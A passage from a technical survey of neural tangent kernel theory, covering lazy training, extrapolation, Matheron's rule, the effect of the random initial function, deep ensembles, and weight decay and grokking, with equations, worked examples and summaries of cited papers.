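where $\sigma$ is the activation function and all initial weights are independent standard Gaussians. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ is the NTK scaling. The derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$ is $\sigma(b_j\cdot x)/\sqrt{m}$, so the kernel is an average over neurons, and in a wide network this average comes out nearly the same for every random draw. If each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in a helpful direction, the $m$ contributions of size $1/m$ add up to an output change of about 1. Meanwhile each neuron's activation changes by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 1%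 for 10,000 neurons.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that, as the hidden layers of a fully connected network of any depth widen, its kernel at initialization approaches a fixed limit and stays there throughout training. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. The initial function remains random however wide the network is, with a Gaussian distribution in the infinite-width limit.

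For networks of finite width $m$, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the gap between the network and its linearization is at most of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ throughout training. The proof assumes a small enough learning rate and inputs of norm at most 1. When they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits, the change in the kernel shrank faster, roughly as $1/m$.

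A finite network's initial kernel differs from the infinite-width limit by more than that, about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the network's own kernel gave better predictions than the limiting one. A residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all of CIFAR-10, also stayed close to its linearization. The linearization's error grew with the size of the training set, and with cross-entropy loss it could become much larger late in training.

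Width is not the underlying cause, however. Chizat and colleagues compared how much one small gradient step changes the loss with how much it changes the features, both in relative terms. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \lVert f_0(X) - y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2 f\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert^2} \ll 1,$$

where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the parameters, at $\theta_0$. Multiplying the model's output by a factor $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$, provided that the initial output does not grow as well. Chizat and colleagues kept the initial output at zero in much of their work for this reason.

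The effect appears even in a model with a single weight. Let $f(x) = \alpha(w^2 - 1)x$ with $w_0 = 1$, so that the initial function is zero, and train it on the input 1 with target 1. An exact fit requires $w^2 = 1 + 1/\alpha$. The kernel at the training input is $(2\alpha w)^2$, so training multiplies it by $1 + 1/\alpha$. The kernel doubles when $\alpha = 1$ and grows by 1% when $\alpha = 100$.

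The same criterion explains the role of the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the factor in front of the sum over neurons is $\alpha(m)$ instead, the average $\kappa$ is at most of order $m^{-1/2} + 1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. This bound goes to zero as the network widens when $\alpha(m) = 1/\sqrt{m}$, but not when $\alpha(m) = 1/m$, in which case a network of any width can learn features.

In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, lazy networks had lower test accuracy than ordinarily trained ones. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7% when its output was multiplied by ten million to make it lazy. A widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. But the lazy networks had only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their own training images, despite having more than enough parameters to fit them. Chizat and colleagues attribute low training accuracy in this regime to a badly conditioned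 linearized model, in which training makes almost no progress along many directions. The lazy networks were therefore tested far from convergence, and the paper cites a linearized network with a special architecture that reached 77.4%.

Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning, whereas Lee and colleagues thought that many realistic networks might be close to it. Their experimental results are easier to reconcile, because sufficiently wide networks with small learning rates can be lazy even if the networks that performed best in Chizat's comparison were not.

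Jacot and colleagues found that each hidden activation in a lazy network changes less as the network gets wider, but that the changes together remain significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) challenges the conclusion that hidden activations in infinitely wide lazy networks do not vary.

Even if the kernel changes during training, the trained output is still $f_0(x)$ plus a sum over training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) restates this identity, which comes from Pedro Domingos and holds for any differentiable model under gradient flow. The kernel values in the sum now accumulate along the whole training path, so the initial features no longer determine the correction.

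### Far from the data

What a lazy network predicts far from its training data depends on whether its kernel fades, and for ordinary ReLU networks it does not. For a single input $x$ and a wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, all with standard Gaussian initial values, averaging over the neurons gives

$$K(x,0) = \frac{|x| + 2(\pi - \arctan|x|)}{2\pi}.$$

This equals 1 at $x = 0$ and grows like $|x|/(2\pi)$ for large $|x|$. The table shows the trained predictions for the earlier example, with $f_0(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x$ and a target of 1 at $x = 0$.

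| Input | Before training | Gaussian kernel | Kernel $1 + xx'$ | ReLU network kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.185 | 1.500 | 1.427 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.709 | 2.500 | 2.564 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 5.200 | 6.000 | 6.899 |

With the ReLU kernel, one example at the origin changes the prediction at 10 by 1.7, about twice as much as it changes the prediction at the origin. Far from the origin in either direction, the correction is nearly linear.

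Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a general version for lazy ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Along any ray from the origin, the slope of the trained function approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance. This happens because each neuron is on or off depending on the sign of its input. Far along a ray, moving further out flips very few neurons, and the features of the rest grow in proportion to the distance. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The predictions became linear just beyond the training data, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic and cosine targets.

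Linear targets are easier to extrapolate, but only if the training inputs cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues showed that for inputs with $d$ coordinates, $2d$ examples can be enough if they consist of $d$ orthogonal inputs and their negatives. The negatives matter because a ReLU function can have different slopes on the two sides of the origin. When the training inputs covered only some directions, the extrapolation error was much larger. The $2d$ result is for the minimum-norm function, which corresponds to $f_0 = 0$. A network with a random initial function would also keep the part of that function that vanishes on the $2d$ examples. This part can change the slope along a ray, because ReLU networks are linear far from the origin even before training.

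Straight lines are not the only possibility. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers training data that lie extremely far from the origin, all in one direction, and predictions near the origin. This is a different problem from the reverse arrangement because shifting all the inputs changes the NTK. Kim concludes that the lazy ReLU network extrapolates quadratically there. The one-input network gives a direct check. For a training input at $-T$ with $T$ very large,

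$$\frac{K(x,-T)}{T} \approx \frac{1}{2\pi} - \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x\arctan x}{\pi},$$

and near zero the last term is $x^2/\pi - x^4/(3\pi)$ plus smaller terms. Kim states that all derivatives above the second vanish. In this example the fourth does not, so the quadratic describes the function only close to the origin.

Layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the values in a layer so that they have mean zero and variance one, can prevent this growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps $K(x,x)$ below a constant for all inputs. The correction then stays bounded however far the input is from the data, whereas without layer normalization some training sets make it grow without limit.

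They also trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalization had an $R^2$ of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for those without it, although all the networks did about equally well on small proteins.

The architecture alone does not provide this guarantee. Ziomek and colleagues showed that networks with layer normalization can fit the training data and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Gradient descent avoids these solutions in the lazy regime because it adds only the minimum-norm correction. The bound applies to infinitely wide networks and to their average output over random initializations, in which the initial function cancels out. The further away an input is, the wider a finite network must be for the theory to describe its output there, so the formula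 may fail far enough away for a network of fixed size.

### Matheron's rule

Statisticians use the same formula to draw random functions that pass through given points. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, the process is determined by a kernel $Q$, where $Q(x,x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. The process can serve as a Bayesian prior, a distribution over functions before any data arrive. Conditioning on exact values $y$ at the inputs $X$ gives the posterior, a distribution over functions that match those values.

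To draw from the posterior, Matheron's rule starts with a draw $f_0$ from the prior and corrects it:

$$f_0(x) + Q(x,X)\,Q(X,X)^{-1}\,(y - f_0(X)).$$

Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, trace the rule to Matheron's work in geostatistics in the early 1970s and note that it was rediscovered in astrophysics in 1991. They use it to avoid computing the posterior covariance matrix for the full set of test inputs, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many.

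The rule works because of the part of $f_0$ that vanishes on the data, $f_0(x) - Q(x,X)Q(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)$. Its covariance with the values $f_0(X)$ is

$$Q(x,X) - Q(x,X)\,Q(X,X)^{-1}Q(X,X) = 0.$$

Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so observing the function at $X$ gives no information about this part. A posterior draw can therefore keep it unchanged and replace $f_0(X)$ with the observed values.

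Gradient descent follows this rule exactly if the correction's kernel equals the covariance of the initial function, up to a constant factor. A linear model with independent Gaussian starting weights of variance $\sigma^2$ meets this condition. Its initial function has covariance $\sigma^2\,x\cdot x'$, its correction uses the kernel $x \cdot x'$, and the factor $\sigma^2$ cancels in the rule. Each training run from random weights then produces one draw from the posterior for noise-free targets, and the draw's randomness comes from the frozen component.

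When all layers of a wide network are trained, $K$ and $Q$ differ. The gradients with respect to the last layer's weights are the activations of the final hidden layer, and their inner product gives $Q$. $K$ adds terms from the earlier layers' gradients. Lee and colleagues found that the trained networks are therefore not draws from any Bayesian posterior, except in special cases where $K$ is a multiple of $Q$. If training changes only the last layer, $K$ equals $Q$ and the trained networks are exact draws from the posterior.

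In the one-input ReLU network with one training point at 0, the initial function has a variance of 5 at $x = 3$. After training, the predictions there have a variance of about 3.90 across random initializations. The posterior variance is about 3.79 if the prior kernel is $Q$, and 8.83 if it is $K$. The trained predictions have the same mean as the posterior for $K$, but less than half its variance. Anyone who treats the spread of trained networks' predictions as Bayesian uncertainty under the NTK would therefore be overconfident at $x = 3$.

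He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, correct the mismatch by adding to each network a second random function that training does not change. Its covariance is $K - Q$, so the initial functions of the modified networks have covariance $K$ and Matheron's rule applies exactly in the infinite-width limit. They prove that ensembles of these networks make more cautious predictions than ensembles of ordinary networks.

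Another Bayesian interpretation needs no such repair because it treats the initial function as fixed. For any given $f_0$, as Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, point out, the trained function is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel $K$ and prior mean $f_0$. The initial function is then the model's best guess before it sees any data. They also allow for noisy targets by adding the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, which changes the formula to

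$$f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,(K(X,X) + \beta I)^{-1}\,(y - f_0(X)).$$

The number $\beta$ acts as the variance of the noise. In the Gaussian-kernel example, setting $\beta = 1$ halves the correction, so the model predicts 0.6 at the training input instead of 1. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that wide networks stay lazy with this penalty.

When data are noisy, a posterior draw needs more randomness than the starting weights provide. In *Sampling-Based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace*, Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) add this randomness by training a linear model to fit random noise, with a penalty on the distance between its weights and a random draw of the weights. The solution is given by Matheron's rule with a noise term, and adding it to the posterior mean produces a posterior draw. They linearized networks with millions of parameters around their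 trained weights and used this method to estimate the networks' uncertainty.

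## The random initial function of a wide network: its effects and its removal

With one hidden layer and the NTK scaling, the initial function $f_0(x)$ is the sum of $m$ terms $a_j\,\sigma(b_j\cdot x)$, one per neuron, divided by $\sqrt{m}$. The terms are independent and the output weights $a_j$ have mean zero, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum with typical size proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ gives a random function whose size does not depend on the width. For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian weights and no biases, the variance of $f_0(x)$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ for any $m$. The Gaussian limit of $f_0$ follows from the central limit theorem, an argument that *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) credits to Radford Neal's 1996 work.

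The factor that makes the network lazy therefore also keeps the initial function from vanishing. If the factor were $1/m$ instead, $f_0$ would shrink to zero as the network widened, but the network could then learn features. Practitioners usually rescale regression targets to a size of about one, so a lazy network's initial function can be as large as the function it has to learn.

### The error that remains after training

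A lazy network ends at the zero-start solution (the one it would reach if $f_0$ were zero) plus a leftover from $f_0$. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) show in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that this leftover is $f_0$ minus what the same model would learn if it started from zero and trained on the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs.

Let $g$ be the zero-start solution, $r$ the leftover and $f^*$ the true function, and suppose that the targets contain no noise. The trained network's error is then $(g - f^*) + r$. Because $r$ depends linearly on $f_0$, which has mean zero over random initializations, $r$ also has mean zero, and the cross term drops out of the expected squared error:

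$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g + r - f^*\rVert^2 = \lVert g - f^*\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r\rVert^2.$$

The norm here averages the squared error over inputs. The extra term is never negative and does not depend on the targets. As in the linear model, a particular $f_0$ can reduce the error, but a random one increases it on average.

In the one-input ReLU network from the previous section, with a single training point at 0, the extra term is 0.44 at $x = 1$ and 44.9 at $x = 10$. The output variance at these inputs was 1 and 50.5 before training, so training removed 56% of the variance at $x = 1$ and 11% at $x = 10$.

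Zhang, Xu and colleagues first sampled 10 training points from $\sin(4x)$ between −1 and 1 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons. The network passed through every point but oscillated between them, while a version with a zero initial function gave a much flatter curve. The formula accurately predicted the oscillating outputs at the test inputs. The leftover consisted mainly of the high-frequency part of $f_0$, which 10 points are too few to determine. However, the standard deviation of the initial weights was ten times that of Glorot initialization, a common default. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights, this can make the initial output up to a thousand times larger, so the experiment confirms the formula but exaggerates the size of the problem.

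The second experiment used the Boston housing data, with 400 training examples and 106 test examples, and a network with a single hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. The initial weights were five times the Glorot scale. The formula again predicted the test outputs well, and removing the initial function made the test error much smaller.

A third experiment, on MNIST, was outside the lazy regime. The network had four hidden layers of only 400 neurons each and was trained with Adam and the cross-entropy loss. With the initial function removed, training and test accuracy both exceeded 90% after one pass through the data, and the network generalized better than the standard one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues remark that the advantage is greatest early in training, so some of the gain probably comes from faster learning rather than from removing a part of the initial function that training would never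 have erased.

The formula does not apply to that experiment, because cross-entropy has no finite minimizer and the weights can move far from their initial values. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that a penalty on the distance from the initial weights keeps a wide network in the lazy regime under cross-entropy too.

### Starting from the zero function

Making all the initial weights very small would shrink $f_0$, but it would also shrink the kernel. Training would become slow and might no longer be lazy, because the loss has a saddle point where all weights are zero.

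Mirrored initialization avoids this by using two copies of the network with identical initial weights, $\theta' = \theta$, and training the scaled difference

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,f(x;\theta) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,f(x;\theta').$$

The copies cancel at the start, so the initial function is exactly zero, but their gradients do not cancel. The gradient of $F$ is $\nabla f/\sqrt{2}$ with respect to $\theta$ and $-\nabla f/\sqrt{2}$ with respect to $\theta'$. Each copy contributes $K/2$ to the kernel, so the total is $K$, the same as for a single copy. The first training step moves the copies in opposite directions, and from then on they compute different functions. The method doubles the number of parameters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who call it antisymmetrical initialization, proved that in the lazy regime it removes $f_0$ and changes nothing else.

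The simpler "doubling trick" of Chizat and colleagues duplicates only the neurons in the last hidden layer, giving each copy the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. This also makes the initial function zero, but it changes the kernel of a deep network. A small change to a weight in an earlier layer affects a neuron and its copy equally, and their opposite outgoing weights cancel the effect. At initialization, the earlier layers therefore contribute nothing to the kernel, while the contributions of the weights into and out of the paired neurons double. A network with a single hidden layer has no earlier layers, so its whole kernel doubles. This changes the speed of training but not the trained function, because the factor of two cancels in $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$.

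In the $\sin(4x)$ experiment, both methods removed the oscillations, but the loss fell much faster with mirrored initialization. It also fell faster than in a control network of twice the size with ordinary random weights, so the extra parameters do not explain the difference.

### How slowly the leftover shrinks

Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated how quickly the remaining effect of the initial function shrinks as training data increase. They first showed that a lazy network starting from $f_0$ with true function $f^*$ has the same error throughout training as one starting from zero with true function $f^* - f_0$. A random start therefore in effect changes the function the network has to learn to one that is at least as rough as the rougher of $f^*$ and $f_0$, unless their rough parts happen to cancel.

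Here roughness is relative to the kernel. A kernel has eigenfunctions $e_i$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that decrease with $i$, and gradient descent learns those with small eigenvalues slowly. A function $\sum_i c_i e_i$ has smoothness of at least $s$ if

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^{-s} c_i^2 < \infty.$$

Functions with $s = 1$ belong to the kernel's own space, and larger values of $s$ mean smoother functions.

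For ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, the eigenvalues of the NTK fall as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$. The expected squared coefficients of the initial function fall as $i^{-(d+3)/d}$, only a little faster when $d$ is large. With these rates, the sum converges only for $s < 3/(d+1)$. Chen and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a random initial function satisfies the condition for every $s$ below this threshold and for none at or above it.

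A lazy network that starts from zero can learn a function of smoothness $s$ from $n$ noisy examples with a squared error of order $n^{-s(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)}$. With a random start, if training stops at the right time, the error falls at essentially the rate for $s = 3/(d+1)$, which is $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Chen and colleagues also proved that this error falls no faster, however smooth the target is and whenever training stops, provided that training time grows with $n$.

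The table compares a random start with a zero start for a target of smoothness 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels.

| Input dimension | Initial function | Squared error | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | random | $n^{-0.231}$ | 20 times |
| 10 | zero | $n^{-0.524}$ | 3.8 times |
| 784 | random | $n^{-0.0038}$ | about $10^{79}$ times |
| 784 | zero | $n^{-0.500}$ | 4 times |

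In simulations with 5 and 10 inputs and a smooth target, wide networks with mirrored initialization improved faster as data were added than those with standard initialization.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the smoothness of real classification problems relative to the kernel of a network with one hidden layer. Their estimates were 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.09 for CIFAR-10, all far above the smoothness of a random initial function, which is below 0.004 in these dimensions. If lazy theory described practical networks, standard initialization would ruin their performance on such data. It does not, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot fully explain why real networks generalize.

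The conclusion is plausible, but the rate alone can overstate the damage because it describes how the error shrinks at very large $n$, not how large the slowly shrinking part is. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, the constant, linear and quadratic parts of $f_0$ account for about 98% of its variance. With 784 inputs, about 308,000 coefficients determine these parts, so a large but feasible dataset could in principle remove most of $f_0$. The extreme rate applies to the remaining 2% of the variance. For CIFAR-10, however, the theory predicts slow learning even when mirrored initialization sets $f_0$ to zero. A smoothness of 0.09 gives a rate of about $n^{-0.083}$, so halving the error would take about 4,400 times as much data.

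Proofs still commonly assume that the initial function $f_0$ is zero. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that deep lazy ReLU networks can learn as fast as the best kernel methods, with a width that grows only polynomially with depth, sample size and input dimension. Zhou, Wang and colleagues make $f_0$ zero with a symmetric initialization. They say this mainly simplifies the analysis and can be dropped by accounting for an additional error. Given the lower bound of Chen and colleagues, that error could determine the whole rate. The symmetric initialization also pairs neurons in the last hidden layer, as the doubling trick does, so the earlier layers contribute nothing to the network's kernel at the start.

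### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

The same leftover can be useful when several networks train on the same data. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights. Its prediction is the average of their outputs, and practitioners use the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

In the infinite-width lazy limit, all ensemble members have the same kernel and therefore the same zero-start solution. They differ only in their leftovers, which are zero at the training inputs and usually grow with distance from them, so the members' predictions differ only away from the training inputs. Averaging $M$ members divides the extra error term by $M$. Mirrored initialization would remove the differences between predictions by making all the members identical in this limit.

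Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a random function deliberately. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. Training fits the sum to the data, so the trainable network has to cancel the fixed one at the training inputs but need not do so elsewhere. They proved that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact draws from the Bayesian posterior, as Matheron's rule does, if it also adds noise to the targets and penalizes the size of the trainable weights.

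Their application was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. An ensemble whose members all predict zero reward for unfamiliar situations gives the program no reason to explore them. With random priors, some member is likely to predict a high reward for such situations. The program follows one randomly chosen member for a whole episode, so it will sometimes explore them.

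One test was a grid in which the program moves left or right for $N$ steps. Every move to the right carries a small penalty, and only a program that moves right every time reaches the reward. Exploring by random moves takes at least about $2^N$ episodes. Ensembles of 20 networks with random priors solved the problem in a number of episodes that grew roughly as $N^3$, for sizes up to 60. Ensembles without random priors did not scale to large grids, and penalizing the distance from the initial weights hardly helped. In a harder task, swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, only the ensemble with random priors earned a positive reward.

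Each ordinary member also had a random initial function, so in principle it already had a prior. But these were small networks trained with Adam, and nothing guarantees that such training preserves the initial function away from the data. Training does not change the fixed network. Osband and colleagues also suggest that the fixed network separates two roles of the initial weights, as a prior and as a starting point for optimization.

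When all layers of a wide network are trained, even this method gives exact posterior draws only with the extra random function introduced by He and colleagues, which has covariance $K - Q$. They construct it by drawing a second set of random weights, setting those of the last layer to zero, and taking the inner product of the resulting vector with the network's gradient at initialization.

Ensembles of ten networks with this addition, trained on MNIST digits, were much less confident on images of letters than standard ensembles were. On a combined test set of digits and letters, their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6 had an error more than 15% lower than those of the other ensembles, but their error on ordinary MNIST test digits rose by about 0.2%. In predicting flight delays, they did slightly worse than standard ensembles on test data similar to the training data and better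 as the data shifted. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also tested on photographs of house numbers, the relation between confidence and error did not clearly differ between ensembles with and without the addition.

### What the disagreement measures

Random network distillation measures the leftover without an ensemble. A single network trains to imitate a fixed random network on the training inputs, and its error on a new input serves as a measure of novelty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, explain why this works for infinitely wide networks. The imitation error is the difference between two independent leftovers, one from each network, so half its expected square equals the variance of a deep ensemble. In simulations with 10 training points, the two measures came closer together as the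 networks widened. With a target function modeled on He and colleagues' repair, the errors become draws from the posterior, centered on zero.

However, the scale of the disagreement is arbitrary. For a linear model whose initial weights have variance $\alpha^2$, the formula for the final weights implies that the ensemble's variance at an input $x$ is $\alpha^2\lVert P_\perp x\rVert^2$. If the true weights come from a prior with variance $\tau^2$, the correct posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_\perp x\rVert^2$. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, points out that the ratio of the two, $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, can take any value because $\alpha$ is a training setting. In ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 examples, the measured variance matched the predicted variance with a median error of 1.9%. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training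 procedure and not what the data leave unknown. This is right about the size of the estimate, but the ratio is the same for every input, so in this model the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by how poorly the data determine them.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies ensembles of models with fixed random features and output weights trained from zero. Each model ends at its minimum-norm solution, and the models disagree because each has a different finite set of features. The average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many features, and the variance at an input is the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and that of the larger model. Dern and colleagues argue that this variance does not generally correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty.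 Their result does not carry over directly to lazy networks with standard initialization, whose disagreement also includes what remains of their random initial functions after training.

The networks in an ensemble can also stop disagreeing while uncertainty remains. Young considers a hidden bit that affects the label at one input but not at another. All observations come from the second input, so the best available prediction at the first is 50%. Eight small networks trained on many simulated cases all learned this answer, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats. The uncertainty due to the hidden bit stayed at 0.368 nats. Training covered the first input, so it removed the networks' initial differences there without revealing the bit.

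The lazy formula does not determine how much disagreement to expect among networks of practical size. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks used in place of engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. Its members can converge to similar functions and agree on a wrong answer, so engineers have to test whether the members disagree more on unfamiliar designs.

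## Training rules that move or erase the frozen component

How much of the initial function remains after training depends on the training rule as well as the data. Gradient descent preserves the frozen component because every update is a weighted sum of training inputs, but many common training rules make updates that don't have this form. The calculations below are for a linear model except where a network is specified.

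### Weight decay

As Krogh and Hertz found, weight decay makes the frozen component shrink exponentially. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies it by the same factor:

$$P_\perp w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,P_\perp w_t.$$

If $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, about 37% of the frozen component remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. If the learning rate changes during training, the remaining fraction is about $e^{-\lambda\sum\eta_t}$. For example, if $\eta\lambda$ falls linearly from 0.0001 to zero over 10,000 steps, 61% remains.

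In the earlier example with input $(1,1)$, target 2 and initial weights $(3,1)$, training with a learning rate of 0.25 and weight decay $\lambda = 0.0004$ brings the weights close to $(2,0)$ within a dozen steps. Without decay, they would end there. With decay, they then drift along the line of solutions toward $(1,1)$. After 10,000 steps they are near $(1.37, 0.63)$, and the prediction on $(1,-1)$ has fallen from 2 to 0.74, while the output on the training input has hardly changed.

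Researchers call this delayed fall in test error, long after training error has fallen, grokking. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates it with three weights and one training example, which has input $(1,1,1)$ and target 3. The weights first reach the plane of solutions and then move directly to about $(1,1,1)$, the correct rule for adding any three numbers. Decay finds this rule only because it is the smallest solution. Tripling the first number also fits the example, and if that were the correct rule, decay would move the weights away from it.

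In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that the delay in a linear model can be arbitrarily long, because it grows as $1/\lambda$ while the time needed to fit the training data hardly depends on $\lambda$. Their standard experiment has 100 examples, 1,000 weights with unit initial variance and $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$. Their bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 by about step 1,500 and that the test error stays above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. Calculating the average test error directly shows that it falls below 0.01 at about step 23,000. Initial weights ten times as large would add another 23,000 steps.

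However, the true weights in this experiment are so small that a model that always outputs zero has a test error of 0.001. The late improvement therefore comes from the decay of the initial weights, not from learning more about the true ones. In general, weight decay removes $P_\perp w_0$ from the error but leaves $P_\perp w^*$, the part of the true weights that the data do not determine.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) extends the two-phase picture to a broad class of smooth losses. As the weight decay strength $\lambda$ approaches zero, the weights first follow the path they would take without decay. Around time $1/\lambda$, they begin to drift along the set of solutions in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The theory does not cover ReLU networks, but one with 100 hidden neurons behaved similarly. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it fitted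 ten points by about time 1 and reached a much better solution with smaller weights by about time 100,000. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that weight decay can also make ReLU networks less sensitive to input changes orthogonal to the data.

Decay toward the starting weights, unlike decay toward zero, leaves the frozen component unchanged. The penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$, which Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used to model noisy targets, subtracts a multiple of $w_t - w_0$ at each step, and this displacement starts at zero and stays in the data span. The difference matters in fine-tuning, where the initial weights contain what the model learned earlier. Decay toward zero slowly erases that knowledge in directions the new data do not cover, although a short run may erase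 very little. With $\eta\lambda = 10^{-6}$, 1,000 steps remove 0.1% of the frozen component.

### Leaving the kernel solution late

In a network, weight decay also shrinks the weights that determine the features, so the usual argument for lazy training no longer applies, because it assumes that weights stay close to their initial values. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a network can still stay at the kernel solution for a long time. Their networks initially compute the zero function and have weights $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector and $\alpha$ is large. They are also homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$.

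In the first phase of training, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_t \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta.$$

They shrink a great deal but hardly change direction. A small change in direction is enough to fit the data because the output scales with $(\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L$, which is still large. The features therefore keep their initial proportions, and the network computes the minimum-norm function for its initial kernel. This ends when $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ has fallen to about 1, at

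$$t \approx \frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

For regression, Lyu and colleagues proved that in the limit of large $\alpha$ the network still computes the kernel solution at 99% of this time. By 101% of it, the weights are close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data. In the linear model, predictions instead drift gradually as the frozen component shrinks. The network's initial function is zero, so shrinking its weights without changing their direction does not change its predictions. The initial weights affect the predictions through the kernel, which changes only at the end.

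One experiment used a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries as training data. At initialization, changing the weights to fit one entry does not affect any other entry (except its mirror image, since the matrix is symmetric), so the kernel solution fills the missing entries with zeros. Training fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and the test error dropped after about a million. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\eta\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives 230,000 steps for this drop, so it is only a rough guide for moderate $\alpha$.

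A two-layer ReLU network learning addition modulo 97 fitted its training examples within a million steps, when its test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy reached 100% by about ten million steps. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed this rise.

The late solution can also be worse. Lyu and colleagues built a classification problem that suits the kernel solution and trained a diagonal linear network on it. In this network the weight on coordinate $k$ is $u_k^2 - v_k^2$, so a small parameter norm favors solutions that use few coordinates. Test accuracy first reached 100% and much later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

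### Adaptive methods

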